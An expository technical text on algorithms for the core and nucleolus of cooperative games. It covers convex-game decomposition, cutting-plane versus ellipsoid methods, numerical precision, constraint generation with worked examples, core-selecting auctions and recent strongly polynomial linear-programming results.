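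That search starts from a flow f₀ with the largest excess. Any other flow differs from f₀ by detours, which are paths or cycles along which one adds or reroutes a unit of flow. No detour can increase the excess, because f₀ already has the largest. If f₀ is in L and the other flow is not, at least one of the detours is outside L, and applying that detour alone lowers the excess no more than applying all of them. In that case, it is enough to find the detour outside L that lowers the excess least.

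The algorithm here also uses remainders modulo small primes. It makes a copy of each junction for every remainder and looks for shortest routes that end with a nonzero remainder. If such a route passes through a junction twice, it splits into cycles and at most one path. At least one of these pieces lies outside L and is at most as long as the whole route. That piece may be a cycle, which is acceptable here because a flow can change along a cycle. The same step fails in the NP-hard path problem, where only a path counts as a solution.

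Computing the nucleolus of a flow game is NP-hard when capacities are larger. The search for the best flow outside L still works in this case, so something else must make the problem hard.

### Convex games

The prekernel of a convex game contains only the nucleolus, so the ellipsoid-based algorithm of Faigle and colleagues computes the nucleolus for these games. In September 2025, Maggiorano and colleagues published an alternative that splits the game into smaller ones and does not need the ellipsoid method.

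An optimal dual solution of the least-core program identifies a coalition S whose excess is ε₁ throughout the least core. The nucleolus x therefore pays S a total of v(S) − ε₁ and gives the rest to the other players. Each total is then divided by solving a smaller game on the players who share it. In the game on S, a coalition T can act alone or join with everyone outside S and pay them their nucleolus payoffs, so its new value is the larger of v(T) and v(T ∪ (N∖S)) − x(N∖S). This smaller game is again convex, and its nucleolus gives the players in S the same payoffs as x.

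After k splits, a coalition could hire any combination of the k groups that have been removed, which gives 2^k possibilities. An unpublished manuscript by Jeroen Kuipers claimed that it was enough to compare hiring nobody with hiring everybody. Maggiorano and colleagues found a counterexample with four players:

| Coalitions | Value |
|---|---|
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,3,4} | 3 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | 6 |
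| {1,2,3,4} | 10 |
| all others | 0 |

The least-core program fixes the payoffs of players 3 and 4 at 2 each, which leaves 6 for players 1 and 2. Player 2's value in the smaller game is 1, because a coalition with only player 3 earns 3 and player 3 receives 2. Player 2 would earn 0 alone, and a coalition with both players 3 and 4 would earn 3, less than the 4 they receive together. Player 1's value is 0. The nucleolus of a two-player game splits the surplus equally, so it gives 2.5 to player 1 and 3.5 to player 2. Under Kuipers's rule, player 2's value would be 0 and both players would get 3.

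The fix again uses convexity. The gain from hiring a set of groups is a supermodular function of that set, so submodular minimisation finds the best set without trying all 2^k sets.

Maggiorano and colleagues also compute ε₁ without the ellipsoid method. To test a candidate ε, they eliminate one player's payoff. Each coalition S of the remaining players then has a lower limit on its total, v(S) − ε, and an upper limit, v(N) − v(N∖S) + ε, because the players outside S must get at least v(N∖S) − ε. Splitting S into smaller coalitions and adding their limits may give tighter limits. By a theorem of András Frank, suitable payoffs exist exactly when the tightest lower limit is at most the tightest upper limit for every S. A single submodular minimisation checks this condition, with further minimisations nested inside it to find the best splits.

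If the test fails, the coalitions that caused the failure give a better lower bound on ε₁, and this bound becomes the next candidate. In the four-player example, player 4 alone can earn 0 and the other three together can earn 6. The excesses of these two coalitions add up to 6 − 10 = −4, so ε₁ is at least −2, which is its exact value. In general, the search ends after at most 2n − 2 candidates.

The next table compares how many coalition values each method looks up, ignoring constant factors. Here p is the number of lookups for one submodular minimisation, and d is the largest number of digits in a coalition's value.

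| Method | Result | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Kuipers | least-core value | n⁵p² |
| Maggiorano and colleagues | least-core value | n²p² |
| Maggiorano and colleagues | nucleolus | n³p³ |
| Faigle and colleagues (2001) | nucleolus | n¹⁴(n + d)²p |

The last entry is a preliminary estimate by Maggiorano and colleagues. With p = n⁵, the figure they use for the best combinatorial algorithm, their method needs about n¹⁸ lookups and the ellipsoid-based one needs at least n²¹. They caution that neither analysis is likely to be tight, so the comparison does not show which algorithm is faster.

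## Speed, numerical trouble and the methods used in practice

Grötschel and colleagues used the ellipsoid method to prove that many different combinatorial problems are solvable in polynomial time, and so to point out where practical algorithms might be found. They wrote in 1981 that their own algorithms seemed much less efficient than existing ones and were not meant to compete with special-purpose algorithms.

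Anyone who needs an actual allocation has two main alternatives to the ellipsoid method. Later cutting-plane methods keep the polynomial guarantee and call the separation routine far less often. Constraint generation has no polynomial guarantee, but it is simple and often fast.

### Fewer calls to the separation routine

Suppose we want to know whether the core of a 50-player game is empty, and the values are integers of the size found in a matching game with weights up to one million. It is enough to minimise x(N) over the polyhedron P defined by the coalition inequalities, with an error below 1/D, where D is about 3 × 10^28 for 50 players. The ellipsoid method then needs at most 595,000 steps, each with one call to the separation routine.

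Let κ be n times the ratio between the size of the search region and the required accuracy. In this problem κ is about 4 × 10^50, so its natural logarithm is about 117. Nemirovski and Yudin proved in 1983 that every method needs on the order of n log κ oracle calls in the worst case. The ellipsoid method needs on the order of n² log κ. *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization, Convex-Concave Games* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) attributes the extra factor of n to the ellipsoid being only a rough approximation of the region that the cuts leave.

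Pravin Vaidya's 1989 method instead keeps a polytope bounded by a selection of the earlier cuts. It queries the point x of the polytope around which a certain ellipsoid has the largest volume. To define this ellipsoid, write the inequalities as a_i·x ≥ b_i, let s_i = a_i·x − b_i be the slack in inequality i, and let H be the sum of the matrices a_i a_iᵀ/s_i². The ellipsoid consists of the points y with (y − x)ᵀH(y − x) ≤ 1. It lies inside the polytope because moving from x to y changes each slack by at most its value at x. Its volume is largest where log det H is smallest, which for a triangle is the point where the three medians meet.

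The method also drops cuts that have become unimportant, so the polytope never has more than a constant times n faces. It chooses which to drop by computing each cut's leverage score, which measures its importance relative to the others. Recomputing every score at each step is slow. *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (Lee, Sidford and Wong, 2015) uses random sampling to estimate how the scores change from one step to the next. Jiang and colleagues divide the run into phases and recompute the scores between them, which stops errors from building up.

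The table shows the bounds for n = 50 and log κ = 117, ignoring constant factors. "Other operations" excludes the work inside the separation routine.

| Method | Calls | Other operations | Calls for n = 50 | Other operations for n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method, 1979 | n² log κ | n⁴ log κ | 290,000 | 730 million |
| Vaidya, 1989 | n log κ | n^(ω+1) log κ | 5,900 | 63 million |
| Random walk, 2004 | n log κ | n⁷ log κ | 5,900 | 91 trillion |
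| Lee and colleagues, 2015 | n log κ | n³ log³ κ | 5,900 | 200 billion |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2020 | n log κ | n³ log κ | 5,900 | 15 million |

(The random-walk method approximates the centre of gravity of the remaining region by wandering through it at random.)

The 2015 bound looks worse than the ellipsoid method's here because of its log³ κ factor. Lee and colleagues mainly had in mind problems with whole-number answers, where modest accuracy is enough. For an exact decision about a core, D can grow roughly like n^(n/2), so log κ grows at least in proportion to n log n, and cubing it makes the bound much larger. Jiang and colleagues give the same reason for wanting a single factor of log κ, with market equilibrium as their main example.

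The ω in Vaidya's bound is the exponent of matrix multiplication, and the table uses 2.373, the value available to Jiang and colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in n^(2.25+ε) steps, one of the results listed in Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). This lowers the entry from 63 million to 39 million, still above the 2020 bound. These exponents describe growth for very large matrices, so they are a poor guide to the running time with 50 players.

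Calls to the separation routine usually take more time than the other operations. For 50 players, if each call takes n³ steps, or 125,000, the calls take about 37 billion steps in total with the ellipsoid method and about 730 million with the later methods. Separation itself has also become faster. In a convex game it means minimising a submodular function, which took about n⁵ lookups of coalition values, or 310 million, with the 1981 approach. Ene and Nguyen's bound of n² log n gives about 10,000.

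Jiang and colleagues think their bound is probably the best possible, since even basic matrix operations take n² time per call. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), which studies how to minimise a function when one can only compare two points, still uses the 2015 and 2020 bounds as its reference. It recommends cutting-plane methods for high accuracy but warns that their memory use grows at least as fast as the square of the dimension.

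### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

Most software uses floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, and the resulting rounding errors can make the ellipsoid method fail or converge to a wrong solution. Meinhardt (2026) argues in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* that this severely limits the practical value of Faigle and colleagues' ellipsoid-based algorithm for the nucleolus. The method's running time also has no bound when the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, so Faigle and colleagues assume rational numbers.

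Floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish an empty core from a non-empty one when the minimum total m exceeds v(N) by too little. In the 50-player problem, the general bound allows a gap as small as 3 × 10^−29, but if v(N) is 25 million, the next larger floating-point number is about 4 × 10^−9 away.

But the polynomial-time theorem does not rely on floating-point numbers. The proof by Grötschel and colleagues already allows for rounding, but only at very high precision. For the 50-player problem, their formula prescribes 5.85 million binary digits after the point for every matrix entry, so a single matrix takes about 1.8 gigabytes. Meinhardt's objection is a good reason not to run the algorithm in its original form, but it does not undermine the proof.

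A particular game may need far fewer digits. In a matching game with integer weights, m is always a multiple of ½, so an error just below ½ is small enough, and log κ falls from 117 to about 51. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, also reports that inexact cuts do not cause errors to accumulate in Vaidya's method.

One can also compute in floating point and check the result exactly. A solver that ends at a corner can report n independent inequalities that hold there with equality. Solving these n equations in fractions gives the exact corner, and one exact call to the separation routine confirms that no coalition's inequality is violated. If the core is empty, the same inequalities yield balanced weights that prove it. If a check fails, one repeats the calculation with more digits. *Revisiting Tardos's Framework for Linear Programming* gives a more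 systematic way to turn approximate solvers into exact ones, for linear programs whose inequalities are all listed.

#### The cost of the search and the reduced games

Meinhardt also stresses that the algorithm of Faigle and colleagues is polynomial only if the coalition with the largest excess can be found in polynomial time, an explicit condition of their theorem that some games do not meet. Meinhardt's own method solves a sequence of linear equations to find a point of the prekernel, where every two players have equal surpluses against each other. When the prekernel is a single point, that point is the nucleolus. Meinhardt gives a worst-case running time of n³ and reports that n + 1 iterations are typically enough, but the polynomial bound requires a similar assumption about excesses. Comparing surpluses among 50 players requires finding the coalition with the largest excess for each of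 2,450 ordered pairs, which can be hard even when the equations are solved efficiently.

The algorithm of Maggiorano and colleagues for convex games splits the game into smaller ones with the same nucleolus payoffs. Meinhardt objects that the core and the prekernel also carry over to such reduced games, and concludes that the algorithm cannot select the nucleolus from the possible answers.

This does not seem to follow. The core of a smaller game may contain many allocations, but the algorithm computes its nucleolus, which is unique. In the four-player example from the previous section, players 3 and 4 get 2 each, and the smaller game gives 2.5 to player 1 and 3.5 to player 2. In the original game, if player 1 gets a and player 2 gets 6 − a, the excesses that decide the split are −a for {1} and a − 5 for {2,3}. They add up to −5, so the larger one is smallest when both are −2.5, which again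 gives a = 2.5.

Meinhardt hopes that a simpler characterisation of the nucleolus will lead to a polynomial-time algorithm for all games. A new characterisation may well help with particular classes, but it cannot yield such an algorithm for all games unless P = NP, because computing the nucleolus of spanning tree games is NP-hard however it is characterised.

### Constraint generation

Constraint generation uses the same separation routine as the ellipsoid method, but it queries the best point of the current linear program rather than the centre of an ellipsoid. To find out whether the core is empty:

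1. Start with a short list of coalitions, for example the single players.
2. Minimise x(N) subject to the inequalities of the coalitions on the list.
3. If the minimum is above v(N), stop, because the core is empty. Adding more inequalities could only raise the minimum.
4. Otherwise, give the solution x to the separation routine. If it finds a violated coalition other than N, add that coalition to the list and return to step 2.
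5. If it finds none, divide what is left of v(N) among the players. The result is a core allocation.

In the four-player matching game with pairs worth 3, 4 and 3, v(N) is 6. The table shows one possible run, in which the routine returns a coalition with the largest excess and breaks ties in favor of pairs.

| Solution of the linear program | Total | Coalition added | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | {2,3} | 4 |
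| (0, 4, 0, 0) | 4 | {3,4} | 3 |
| (0, 1, 3, 0) | 4 | {1,2} | 2 |
| (0, 3, 3, 0) | 6 | none | – |

The last solution is in the core. The run used seven of the fourteen inequalities, four of them for single players.

The procedure always ends, because a coalition's constraint is never violated again once the coalition is on the list, but it may take up to 2^n − 2 rounds by this argument. Each cut removes a corner of the remaining region but may remove almost nothing else, unlike the ellipsoid method's cuts through the centre. J. E. Kelley published the same scheme for general convex functions in 1960, and for some of these functions it takes exponentially many rounds in the dimension.

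Constraint generation works in practice for several reasons. At most n inequalities are needed to prove that the final minimum is correct, and a routine that looks for the largest excess often finds useful ones early. Each linear program differs from the last by only a few inequalities, so the solver can start from the previous solution. The search can use heuristics in earlier rounds because any violated coalition improves the program. Only the last round requires proof that no violated coalition remains.

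The linear programs are usually solved with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner. In November 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polytopes on which some pairs of corners are more than polynomially many edges apart. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the practical relevance limited, because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real simplex software departs from the textbook rules, for instance by shifting the bounds slightly. Huiberts and others have shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

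Constraint generation also gains a guarantee if its rounds alternate with steps of a cutting-plane method. If the cutting-plane method alone would need K calls, the combination needs at most about 2K. Another option is to query a point in the middle of the current polytope. Lee and colleagues note that such methods, which use the analytic centre, are common in practice.

### Core-selecting auctions

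In 2007, Robert Day and S. Raghavan applied constraint generation to combinatorial auctions, in which bidders make offers for packages of items and the seller accepts the compatible offers with the highest total. The seller and the bidders are the players of a cooperative game. A coalition that includes the seller is worth the highest total of compatible offers from its bidders, and any other coalition is worth nothing. Payments are in the core if no group of bidders could offer the seller more than the winners pay and still do at least as well.

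Suppose bidder 1 offers 8 for item A, bidder 2 offers 8 for B, and bidder 3 offers 8 for C. Bidder 4 offers 10 for A and B together, and bidder 5 offers 10 for B and C together. The best choice is to sell to bidders 1, 2 and 3, whose offers total 24. Under the Vickrey rule, each winner pays what their presence costs the other bidders. Without bidder 1, the best total would be 18, from bidders 3 and 4. With bidder 1, the other winners get items they value at 16, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 2. Bidders 2 and 3 also pay 2 each, so the seller gets 6, although bidder 4 alone offered 10.

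Day and Raghavan look for core payments with the smallest total. Their separation routine reduces each winner's offers by that winner's current profit and selects the best offers again. If the selected offers now total more than the winners pay, the selected bidders and the seller form a coalition whose core constraint is violated.

- At payments (2, 2, 2), each winner's profit is 6, so their offers fall to 2. Bidders 3 and 4 can now offer 12 together, which is more than 6. To keep the seller from switching to them, bidders 1 and 2 must pay at least 10 between them.
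- The smallest total is now 12, for example with payments (8, 2, 2). Bidder 1 has no profit left, so bidders 1 and 5 can offer 18. Bidders 2 and 3 must therefore also pay at least 10 between them.
- The smallest total is still 12, but only the payments (2, 8, 2) achieve it. No selection of the reduced offers exceeds 12, so these payments are in the core.

Bidder 2 pays the most because both losing bidders want item B.

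Selecting the best offers is NP-hard, so no polynomial bound is available for even a single round of this procedure. Integer programming software still solves many realistic cases, and the British regulator Ofcom began using core-selecting rules to sell radio spectrum in 2008. Running times vary widely, and Benedikt Bünz, Sven Seuken and Benjamin Lubin reported in 2015 that the method could take days on hard auctions. They sped it up by adding several inequalities per round. When a violated coalition's packages conflict with separate groups of winners, each group yields its own inequality, and suboptimal selections found during the search can supply more. The added inequalities reduce the number of rounds, which saves much of the time because every round requires a hard search.

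### When the numbers are large

The number of steps in the ellipsoid method depends on the size of the numbers in the problem. In the 50-player game, raising the largest possible weight from a million to a trillion adds about 141,000 steps to the bound, even though the number of edges stays the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons it makes is polynomial in the number of input values, however long those values are. It must also use only polynomial space, so it cannot keep that count low by computing with enormous intermediate numbers.

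In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still called it an outstanding open question whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released one, found by its AI, on 24 November 2026. The algorithm is deterministic, and the proof checker Lean has verified key parts of the work, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

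This algorithm settles a question about linear programs given by a complete coefficient matrix A and vectors b and c. The number of steps may therefore grow with the number of inequalities, and the core of a 50-player game has about 10^15 of them. A strongly polynomial bound in this sense does not give a fast algorithm when the inequalities are known only through a separation routine.

The result often adds little even for cores whose inequalities can be listed. Éva Tardos's 1986 algorithm solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time when the entries of the constraint matrix A are small, however large the numbers in b and c are. The core's inequalities have only zeros and ones in A, so her algorithm already handles the n + m inequalities of a matching game in strongly polynomial time.

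Linear production games benefit more, because the entries of A include the amount of each resource that a good requires, and these amounts can be arbitrary numbers. The new algorithm finds Owen's core allocation in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of players, goods and resources.

*On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* proved that when a polyhedron is known only through a separation routine, no general bound on the number of calls can depend on the dimension alone. Cores are an exception because their inequalities have only 2^n − 2 possible left-hand sides. Constraint generation never needs the same coalition twice, so its number of calls has an exponential bound that depends only on n. Ene and Nguyen's algorithm has a polynomial bound for testing membership in the core of a convex game, and this bound does not depend on the size of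 the values.
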